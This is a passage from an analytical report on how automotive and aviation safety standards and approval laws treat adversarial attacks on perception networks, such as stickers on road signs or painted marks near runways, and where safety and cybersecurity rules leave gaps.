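All three candidates are within the frame-level limits. Candidates 1 and 2 are Pareto-optimal, since each is better than the other on one type of error. Candidate 3 is not, because candidate 1 is better on both. If certified accuracy were a third criterion, candidate 3 would be Pareto-optimal too, and the engineers would have to decide whether its guarantee justified the additional errors. They would need to record their reasons in the development log, as for any other choice.

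A manufacturer could go further and make robustness a requirement. ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it, lets engineers trace a safety requirement to a possible cause of an insufficiency or to a triggering condition, which could include stickers on signs. Candidates 1 and 2 would then fail before average errors were compared.

Manufacturers also have some flexibility if the robust network misses its accuracy requirement. Engineers must report any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs, to those responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then add other safeguards or restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates. Hawkins gives the example of requiring the system to work only up to a certain level of fog. A manufacturer might similarly accept a robust network with a shorter detection range if it also lowered the car's maximum speed. In the earlier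 calculation, a car at 30 mph still had about 43 frames to find the sign.

This makes the minimum less rigid than the fixed pass mark that ruled out network B in the opening example. The manufacturer sets the figure for the network and can revise it, as long as the whole vehicle still meets its limit on missed signs. A robust network that misses more signs in ordinary driving uses up more of that limit. If the limit counts only ordinary driving, the attacks that the network would withstand do not offset those extra misses.

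### Testing and the missing demand for proof

Under the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins restates, engineers must verify that the AI system meets its safety requirements and provide confidence that it has no unintended properties. Each test needs a pass criterion, and the tests must adequately cover the inputs the system is designed for. None of the restated requirements calls for a proof of worst-case behaviour.

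To choose those tests, the specification draws on methods that ISO 26262 recommends for conventional software:

- Engineers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test examples from each group.
- They test boundary values, such as the highest speed at which a function should operate.
- They use knowledge and experience to guess where errors are likely.

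Equivalence classes work for a program that compares a speed with a limit, because the same lines of code handle 41 and 42 km/h. They are much less reliable for a neural network, which may recognise only one of two pictures that a tester would put in the same class. Error guessing is more promising, because it relies on the kind of knowledge that published attacks provide. A tester could reasonably include these attacks, but the method does not specify how strong they should be or when to stop looking.

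The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft of the specification includes "robust learning" among the safety measures for training. It appears in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. An assessor could cite it to ask why a manufacturer had not considered adversarial training, but not to require it.

The specification also refers readers to ISO/IEC 24029, a general series on the robustness of neural networks, for further guidance. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. A draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, has a section on measuring adversarial robustness. Car manufacturers can therefore find recognised methods for producing formal and statistical evidence outside the car standards, and include the results in their assurance argument. They still have to decide which perturbations to cover and what result is good enough.

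### Standards for automated driving

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, applies the same approach to whole driving systems at automation levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when asked, while a level 4 system can manage without one within its ODD. The document's contents list includes example solutions for a quantitative risk acceptance criterion and for validation by calculating collision rates. Both could help a manufacturer derive the permitted number of missed signs, which Hawkins leaves open. But a collision rate is an average over all driving, so it has the same weakness as the frame-level figure when attacks are rare but reliable.

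An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In March 2023, *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gave the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". The published title mentions only safety, but that alone does not show that ISO removed cybersecurity from the annex, because the document as a whole still outlines cybersecurity considerations.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case. It contains long lists of hazards, design problems and common mistakes, and a manufacturer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. The lists are useful for finding gaps in a safety case. But the standard sets no pass mark for driving performance and requires no particular road test, so a manufacturer would still have to choose its own figures for nominal and certified accuracy.

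### The next editions

ISO is revising all of its standards described here. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. It first planned two new parts as publicly available specifications but abandoned both, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in March. On 7 October 2026, it registered two replacements that are to become full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any technology or application.

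Later parts are to contain more detailed rules for machine learning. A requirement for robust or certified accuracy would fit more naturally there than in Part 2, so car manufacturers may wait years for one, if ISO adopts it at all. Further examples may come sooner. DIN, the German standards body, says work on its technical report *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* began in June 2026. The report could show engineers how to include adversarial inputs in a list of test conditions, although it would not require it.

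ISO is also revising the older standards. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO's description of its scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Its Part 8, on supporting processes, had reached the formal draft stage by October.

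## What the law requires before a car is sold

The ISO standards leave most detection figures to the car manufacturer, and approval law almost never sets a minimum accuracy for the perception network. An approval authority may instead test whether the car stops for a dummy pedestrian, or examine the safety case in which the manufacturer argues that the car is safe enough. The network's accuracy affects the outcome of both.

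| Rule | Pass mark | Average or worst case | Deceptive inputs in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | No collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented | Worst case over listed scenarios | None |
| UN Regulation 185 and the matching global technical regulation | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver | Depends on the safety case | Depends on the safety case |
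| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | No unreasonable risk | Average for overall risk, worst case for listed tests | Harmless objects only |
| US standard FMVSS 127 (automatic emergency braking) | No contact in any run, no hard braking in two harmless scenes | Worst case over listed scenarios | Harmless objects only |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Mostly an average | The Act lists no tests |

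### Lane keeping and the competent driver

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane while the person in the driving seat does something else. Wagner, who reviewed its requirements, places such systems at roughly automation level 3. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

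Some of the regulation's requirements test perception indirectly. In the 2021 text, which Lexploria reproduces, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, so it has to judge the distance well. The manufacturer must also declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users, and testers check this distance on a track. The original version requires at least 46 metres. This is the closest the regulation comes to a detection requirement, and it does not specify the share of frames in which the car must detect a road user.

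The cut-in test is more demanding. Another car moves into the lane ahead at a lower speed, and the automated car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v/(2 · 6) + 0.35.

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision, in seconds, is the gap divided by v, measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the automated car travels at 60 km/h and the other at 24 km/h, v is 10 and the limit is 1.18 seconds. The automated car must therefore avoid the collision whenever the gap is more than about 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. With the 0.35 seconds of reaction time added, a camera that takes ten frames per second may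 capture only ten or eleven frames of the other car's movement before braking must begin.

For other situations, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex to the regulation gives two mathematical models of this driver. In one, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the modelled driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

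*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared both models with real drivers in 38 cut-in near-crashes from a large US driving study. One model generally braked later than the drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The other generally braked much earlier, and may have been too sensitive to small sideways movements. A regulator that used the slower model would excuse some crashes that people had avoided, while using the faster one could lead manufacturers to build cars that brake unnecessarily.

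Both models also receive the other car's true position and speed, so they set a standard for how quickly to react to a vehicle but not for how well to recognise one. A car whose network mistakes a certain kind of lorry for open sky fails the test only if testers happen to include such a lorry. The regulation lists no adversarial patterns or altered lane markings among its tests. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks instead.

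### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules take two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, including the EU's members, Japan and the United Kingdom. A separate global technical regulation is also for countries outside that system, such as the United States and China, which must write it into their own law before it takes effect there.

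Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had reported in June that this would take about a month. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The draft sets no single numerical threshold. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads,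 and present a safety case. They must also monitor their vehicles after sale and report on them.

As under the ISO standards, a manufacturer can use a less accurate network if the whole vehicle still drives well enough. The manufacturer could also present certified accuracy as evidence in the safety case. The authority may have reason to ask for this evidence, depending on how it compares the vehicle with a human driver.

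Suppose careful drivers fail to stop at 10 in every million stop signs, mostly through inattention. An automated car misses only 4 in a million under ordinary conditions, but one sign in a million carries a sticker that always makes the car miss it. The car then misses about 5 in a million, half as many as the human drivers. It passes if the authority compares totals, but fails if the authority compares performance in each situation, because a careful driver would almost always stop at the altered sign. The phrase "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" could mean either comparison, but only the second gives the manufacturer a strong reason to invest in robustness.

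### European rules for fully automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. The rules combine listed test scenarios with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, using accident data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles where available. The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours.

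The permitted death rate is an average over all driving, and it is too low to verify by driving alone. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it, the manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take five and a half years to reach that total, so manufacturers have to rely largely on simulation and selected tests.

In the track tests, the vehicle must avoid other road users but must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover. A manhole cover can mislead a sensor by accident, but the tests do not include an object designed to look like an obstacle to a network and like a harmless picture to people.

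At first, the EU approved driverless vehicles only in small series, with a limit on how many of each type could be registered. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 adds detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself with no one inside. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes this as a step from niche pilots to mass-market approval.

### Britain and China

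Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. The Act also aims to make roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. Roads could meet that second aim despite a few failures at altered signs if there were many fewer ordinary crashes. The Act contains no test scenarios, so any test with deceptive inputs would have to come from the principles or later rules.

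China jointly led work on the UN's global technical regulation with the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If China writes the regulation's main requirement into national law unchanged, Chinese authorities will face the same choice between comparing totals and comparing situations. China's industry ministry had already proposed a compulsory standard for driver assistance in September 2025, and that December it gave two level 3 car models conditional approval for specified roads at limited speeds. These restrictions can reduce the number of signs and road users a network has to recognise, but they do not make the network harder to deceive.

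### The American braking standard

US manufacturers certify their own cars, so a federal standard has to specify tests that NHTSA can repeat on a car it has bought. The most relevant one for perception is FMVSS 127, on automatic emergency braking. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets these tests:

| Scene | Car's speed | Light | The car fails if it |
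|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day | touches the other car |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day | touches the other car |
| Car ahead braking | 50 or 80 km/h | Day | touches the other car |
| Adult crossing the road | 10 to 60 km/h | Day, some tests in the dark | touches the dummy |
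| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day | touches the dummy |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and dark | touches the dummy |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and dark | touches the dummy |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Day | brakes too hard |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Day | brakes too hard |

The last two tests check for false activation. The system brakes too hard if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking by the driver. NHTSA chose these two scenes because it considers them the most common and because they address known engineering problems.

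A car must pass every run of the automatic emergency braking tests, and NHTSA set no limit on the number of runs. Manufacturers asked for more tolerance, such as letting a car pass if it avoids contact in five of seven runs. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), explaining that an older brake standard allows repeated attempts because human test drivers vary, whereas no person operates the brakes in the new tests. If a car avoids the dummy in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 97% chance of passing under the five-of-seven rule but only a 48% chance of avoiding contact in all seven runs.

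This makes FMVSS 127 a worst-case rule, but only for a narrow set of conditions. Testers use a dry, even road and clean sensors, and they do not test in rain or fog, or with the car heading towards a low sun. There are no signs or bridges overhead, so a car that mistakes an overhead sign for a vehicle could still pass. The dummies follow a federal specification, so the tests would not reveal a weakness to printed T-shirt patterns like the one in the earlier simulation.

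NHTSA could in principle add a test that uses deceptive patterns. US law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, and it does not need to show that any single existing car already meets every requirement. But a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. A test with a fixed printed pattern would be objective, since every car would face the same one, but manufacturers could train their networks on that pattern and leave them vulnerable to others. A pattern computed separately for each car would test robustness much better, but the result would depend on how good the tester's attack was, which is difficult to reconcile with an objective standard.

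The existing tests have already proved hard to pass. Manufacturers currently have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031 because 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asked for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

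Nearly all new US cars already have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary commitment, and manufacturers have met its last target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The delay would postpone only the legal duty to pass these tests.

### Missed pedestrians against phantom braking

Manufacturers argued that the no-contact rule would force them to make detectors so sensitive that cars would brake when nothing was in the way and cause rear-end crashes. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

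NHTSA calculated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians each year, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of the pedestrian requirements. It found no data on how much more often cars would brake unnecessarily, so it assumed that the rate would stay the same.

NHTSA defended this assumption partly by noting that the standard's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra phantom braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the standard as a whole stopped being worthwhile. That is a good argument for having the standard, but a weaker one for choosing no contact over contact at 10 km/h. For pedestrians, that choice is worth $179.1 million a year, and a much smaller increase in rear-end crashes could cancel it. The manufacturers had no figures for such an increase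 either. NHTSA also argued that well-designed systems would avoid phantom braking, and it gave more weight to the injuries it could estimate.

NHTSA relies on its power over safety defects to address phantom braking that the two false-activation tests don't catch. If a car poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall and repair it, even if the risk arose from an honest attempt to meet a standard. The agency considers individual investigations better suited to phantom braking than a fixed test, because the circumstances in which it happens vary so much.

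In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 US cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. It knew of no crashes or injuries, so the risk alone was enough for a recall. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 newer Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, roughly one for every 1,200 cars. This ratio doesn't measure how often the cars brake in error, because many drivers never complain and a single car may do it many times. NHTSA can act on such evidence without first deciding how many unnecessary stops per million kilometres are acceptable.

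A manufacturer considering a robust but less accurate network therefore faces different legal risks from the two kinds of error. Missing a test dummy even once violates the standard. Braking for a shadow usually doesn't, but it can lead to an investigation and a recall after thousands of cars are on the road. The manufacturer could make the network more sensitive so that it still detects every dummy, but this would cause more phantom braking in traffic.

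## Deliberate deception between safety and security rules

Most of the standards and laws described so far deal with accidents. Their drafters left deliberate attacks to separate security rules, which mainly concern people who break into computers and networks. Someone can paint a pattern beside a runway or put a sticker on a stop sign without breaking into anything, so it is unclear which rules require a manufacturer to prepare for such attacks.

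### Why attacks have no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps and counting the failures. The estimate carries over to later flights because pumps don't fail more often on the flights where a failure would do the most harm. An attacker can pick those flights, such as an approach in poor light by an aircraft whose camera system has a known weakness.

Let a be the number of attacks per flight hour and s the chance that an attack succeeds. Then

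harmful errors per flight hour = a · s.

The FAA's limit for a hazardous failure is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If half of attacks succeed (s = 50%), the attack rate a has to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one attack in five million hours. Attack rates change over time and depend on how the system works, so 15 million flight hours without an attack would not show this with 95% confidence, as they would if a were constant and independent of the system.

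If someone publishes a pattern that works, the attack rate *a* could rise from zero to several attacks a week on every aircraft with the same network. Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose robust training cuts *s* from 50% to 5%. If attackers carry on as before, harmful errors fall by nine tenths. But they might instead give up, or try ten times as often and cancel the benefit. Engineers can't predict which will happen by studying the network, so there is no agreed value to put in a table of failures per hour. "Existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption", according to RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), a standard from the US body that also publishes DO-178C.

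### Difficulty in place of probability

Security rules avoid the need for the missing number by using the difficulty of an attack instead. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out one acceptable method for aircraft. The applicant identifies what an attacker might target and by which paths, then judges the risk from the difficulty of the attack and the severity of its consequences for safety. If the risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection and repeats the assessment. By the end, the systems must either have no identifiable vulnerabilities or have only vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit to cause an unacceptable effect. An ordinarily trained network with a robust accuracy of 0% has an identifiable vulnerability. If the method applied to it, its maker would have to show that attackers can't reach the weakness or that the rest of the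 aircraft makes it harmless.

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), includes an example of how to score the difficulty of an attack. Engineers give points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Engineers then combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The table applies the scheme to three ways of hiding a stop sign, with categories chosen for illustration.

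| | Copy a published sticker | Design one on a public network | Design one on the car's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a day: 0 | up to a month: 4 | up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | layman: 0 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | public: 0 | public: 0 | confidential: 7 |
| Access to the sign | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
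| Total | 0 | 10 | 34 |
| Feasibility | high | high | very low |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The score measures effort, so engineers first have to establish that the attack works on their car. Most published stickers that researchers tried on production cars had no effect. In the right-hand column, an attack that exploits the car's own network gets the lowest risk value, even though it is the most likely to work and is the kind that evaluators assume when they measure robust accuracy. Although the car stays the same, the sticker moves to the left-hand column once someone publishes the result, and its risk value rises from 2 to 5.

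Security authorities expect manufacturers to keep checking for new threats after approval. EASA wants applicants to assess threats they had not foreseen, and to tell operators and the authority if one is unacceptable. Certified accuracy has an advantage under this requirement that it doesn't have in safety analysis, because new attacks within the threat model cannot invalidate a correct proof.

### A painted mark beside a runway

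Since 2009, the FAA has handled aircraft cybersecurity through special conditions, which apply to one design at a time. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) reports that the agency issued 68 of them between 2013 and 2022, and it proposed a general rule, section 25.1319, to replace most of them. The FAA was still issuing special conditions in June 2026, when Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported one for a modification to the Boeing 757. Europe moved earlier, and Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) date the obligation there to 2020, when EASA published its own paragraph 25.1319.

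Both authorities protect aircraft against the same threat, "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". RTCA defines this as a human action that could affect the aircraft and involves accessing, using, disclosing, blocking, disrupting, modifying or destroying "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" without authorisation. The definition includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance.

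A painted mark that misleads a landing camera meets part of this definition, because someone made it on purpose and it could affect the aircraft. One could also argue that the camera is an interface and that the paint modifies the information passing through it. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014) limited the definition to "electronic" information and interfaces, but RTCA's 2018 text omits that word. The exclusion of physical attacks is not decisive either, because the FAA explains a similar exclusion by describing people who get into an aircraft and, for example, cut its wiring, while the painter never touches the aircraft.

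The case against is stronger. The threat is still called an electronic interaction, and EASA describes it in a glossary as deliberate electronic activity or communication without proper authorisation. Paint is not electronic. It may not even be unauthorised, since a farmer under the approach path is normally free to paint a barn roof. Applied to a camera-based landing system that also uses satellite navigation, the definition gives some odd results:

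| Attack | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware alters the image before it reaches the network | Yes | The definition includes malware |
| Forged data in a satellite signal | Yes | The definition includes forged data |
| Jamming of the satellite signal | No | It is an electromagnetic disturbance |
| Laser shone into the camera | Probably not | It is a physical attack or an electromagnetic disturbance |
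| Hacked advertising screen showing a pattern | Arguable | It could count as an effect of an external system |
| The same pattern in paint | Probably not | Nothing electronic happens outside the aircraft |

The screen and the paint could give the network the same image. An applicant might still have to consider one and not the other.

The safety rules do not clearly cover the attacks that the security rules leave out, because the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. RTCA refers physical attacks to the separate field of aviation security and Annex 17 of the ICAO convention. Guards and fences can keep people off a runway, but they do not change how a network responds to a mark, and a camera on approach also captures a lot of land outside the fence. EASA suggests adversarial test cases for trained models, which could reveal some of these weaknesses, but it does not require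 them.

This may be an oversight rather than a decision. The FAA's list of routes by which threats enter new designs includes maintenance laptops, wireless networks, USB devices and satellite navigation data. These all carry digital data, and there was little reason to add a camera before neural networks began to interpret its images. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), the new edition of its process standard issued that October, keeps the same name for the threat. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, July 2026) announced a further document that answers common questions about applying these standards. That document would be a natural place to settle whether a camera counts as an interface.

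### A sticker on a public sign

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main security law for cars in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. For each type of vehicle, it must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, reduce the risks it finds and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high.

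The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a public sign does not touch any component of the car, and the car's electronics keep working normally. But the regulation's definition of a threat is much wider and covers any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A sticker that makes a car run a stop sign fits this definition.

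The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite positions and malicious messages from roadside infrastructure. It therefore covers a false speed limit sent by radio, but it is less clear whether it covers one printed on a sign. The entry "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" could describe a sticker in everyday language, but it appears among threats to the car's external connections. In April 2026 the UK's *UN R155* (2026) proposed changes to the list. The proposal's summary mentions forged messages, viruses and unauthorised access, but not altered signs.

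An authority that wanted manufacturers to consider stickers would not have to wait for them to be added to the list of threats. The risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed threats, and the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done the assessment. But the manufacturer first judges which risks are relevant. If it leaves stickers out or rates their risk as low, the authority's tests will probably focus on other risks.

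The safety standard ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, but that describes a driver who misuses the car better than a stranger who alters a sign. A sticker on a sign therefore falls outside ISO 21448 only if it counts as a cybersecurity threat, in which case the manufacturer should assess it under Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. As long as "cybersecurity threat" means the same thing in the safety and security rules, one or the other covers every sticker. A sticker can still go unassessed if a company's safety team considers it an attack while its security team considers it a perception problem.

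The choice of team could affect what data cars must keep. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, report to the authority at least once a year, and provide data that allow investigators to analyse attacks. If stickers counted as attacks, cars might have to keep the camera images investigators would need to tell a sticker from glare. Over time, these records could supply some of the missing evidence on how often attacks happen.

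Neither route exempts the manufacturer from its ordinary duties. Regulation 155 states that its requirements do not restrict those of other UN regulations. So a manufacturer that installed a robust but less accurate network to protect against adversarial stickers could not cite that purpose to excuse a collision in a lane-keeping test.

### The EU AI Act and its route to vehicles

The EU AI Act is much more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) show in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act divides threats by intention. Its robustness requirement covers accidental errors and faults, while its cybersecurity requirement covers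 attempts by unauthorised third parties to change what a system does. What engineers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under cybersecurity in the Act, so a manufacturer that submitted robust accuracy as evidence of legal robustness would be addressing the wrong requirement.

Nolte and colleagues consider this division artificial, because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts both accidental and deliberate causes as cyber threats. The AI Act nevertheless accepts a certificate under that older law as evidence of cybersecurity, as far as the certificate covers the same requirements. They also trace the division to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The Commission's earlier policy papers had treated resistance to attack as part of robustness.

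Putting a sticker on a road sign to deceive a perception system clearly falls under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The article covers attempts to alter a system's output by exploiting a weakness, and it does not require electronic tampering. But it does not bind car and aircraft makers directly. Under Article 2, very few of the Act's provisions apply to products governed by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval law. Articles 107 to 109 instead amend the vehicle and aviation laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components.

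On the Act's original timetable, these amendments apply from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for AI in products that the Act covers directly, such as toys and medical devices, were to follow a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. For cars and aircraft, those later dates matter less than when the Commission adopts new detailed rules, because the duty arises only then. The Commission's latest amendment to the rules for driverless vehicles came into force in March 2026, before the duty applied. The wording "take into account" also allows the Commission to decide that existing cybersecurity rules are enough.

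The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The Commission had originally asked for the AI Act's standards by April 2025. The draft covers ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and limit attacks, and has separate clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

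The CEN-CENELEC standard defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which excludes a bright patch on a sign, but its definition of model evasion has no such limit and would cover the patch. CEN-CENELEC keep the word "probability" despite the missing failure rate, but explain that it may be subjective and qualitative, so an engineer's judgement that an attack is unlikely would qualify. They state that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may also use another measure and justify it in its documents. A car maker could follow the standard voluntarily but would gain little legal protection, because the presumption of compliance attached to such standards concerns requirements that don't apply directly to car makers.

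### Standards for measuring robustness

The most direct official statement of the conflict between resisting attacks and ordinary safety is in a general report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A note in the report describes the properties that provide resilience to adversarial attacks as "contradictory to those that ensure functional safety properties". The note leaves engineers to address the conflict at a higher level, when they assess whether the whole system is suitable, and gives no method for balancing the two.

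The report says that engineers deciding whether to defend a network should first evaluate the net effect of attacks on safety, taking account of the camera and the processing around the network, and consider who the attackers and victims might be. If the only possible victims are the attackers themselves, protection may be unnecessary. This exemption rarely helps a car or aircraft maker, since an altered sign endangers people who had no part in the attack. The report also warns that diversity among networks is not always enough to stop an attack, and that some defences that clean up the input have failed.

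ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation. Before the assessment, engineers must specify the perturbations that the network should withstand and justify a threshold, so a company cannot choose an easy threshold after seeing the results. However, the draft gives no values for driving or flying.

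One of its methods could mislead an assessor who wants to compare networks. It subtracts a network's performance under difficult conditions from its ordinary performance, and treats the network as robust if the drop is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, a network that scores 95% on ordinary images and 60% under attack fails with a drop of 35. Another that scores 75% and 55% passes with a drop of 20, although it is less accurate in both conditions. A limit on the drop therefore makes sense only alongside a minimum for ordinary accuracy.

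Another method in the draft estimates the probability that a perturbation makes the network fail and compares it with a limit chosen in advance. It can search for rare failures more efficiently than plain random testing. However, the estimate depends on how engineers sample the perturbations, and an attacker chooses them differently.

### Whether the safety case already covers attacks

Engineers and lawyers can read these rules in two ways. One reading is that there is a gap between safety and security, so neither set of rules may cover an altered sign or runway. The aviation rules support this reading most clearly, since the safety guidance leaves out sabotage and the security definition leaves out physical attacks. Even the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, which discusses adversarial attacks in general at some length, does not address how to control the malicious action itself.

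On the other reading, no gap exists, because a safety case must cover every foreseeable input whatever its cause. The pixels that reach a network are the same whether vandals, advertisers or saboteurs altered the sign. According to the same report, noise or a hardware fault can also shift a network's output considerably. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition by its effect on the system, and the new UN and EU rules require automated vehicles to be free from unreasonable risk, without limiting this to accidents. After years of published demonstrations, no manufacturer could plausibly call a sticker on a stop sign unforeseeable. Yan and Yin treat adversarial inputs as both a security risk and a matter for the safety of the intended functionality.

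This second reading is better for cars. The exclusion in ISO 21448 is narrow, and it would be strange to require a manufacturer to consider a sign half hidden by a branch but not one half hidden by a sticker. The gap is harder to dismiss for aircraft because the exclusions are explicit, so an authority would probably have to close it through a special condition or a project agreement.

But including an input in the safety case does not settle how much weight it gets. Engineers usually weigh each hazard by how often it occurs, and a pattern that fools the network almost never arises by chance. An engineer who treats a computed sticker as another kind of dirt will give it a frequency close to zero, and the robust network will appear to bring almost no benefit in exchange for its lower accuracy on ordinary images. The network responds to an image in the same way whatever its cause, but an attacker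 can make a fooling image appear far more often than it would by chance.

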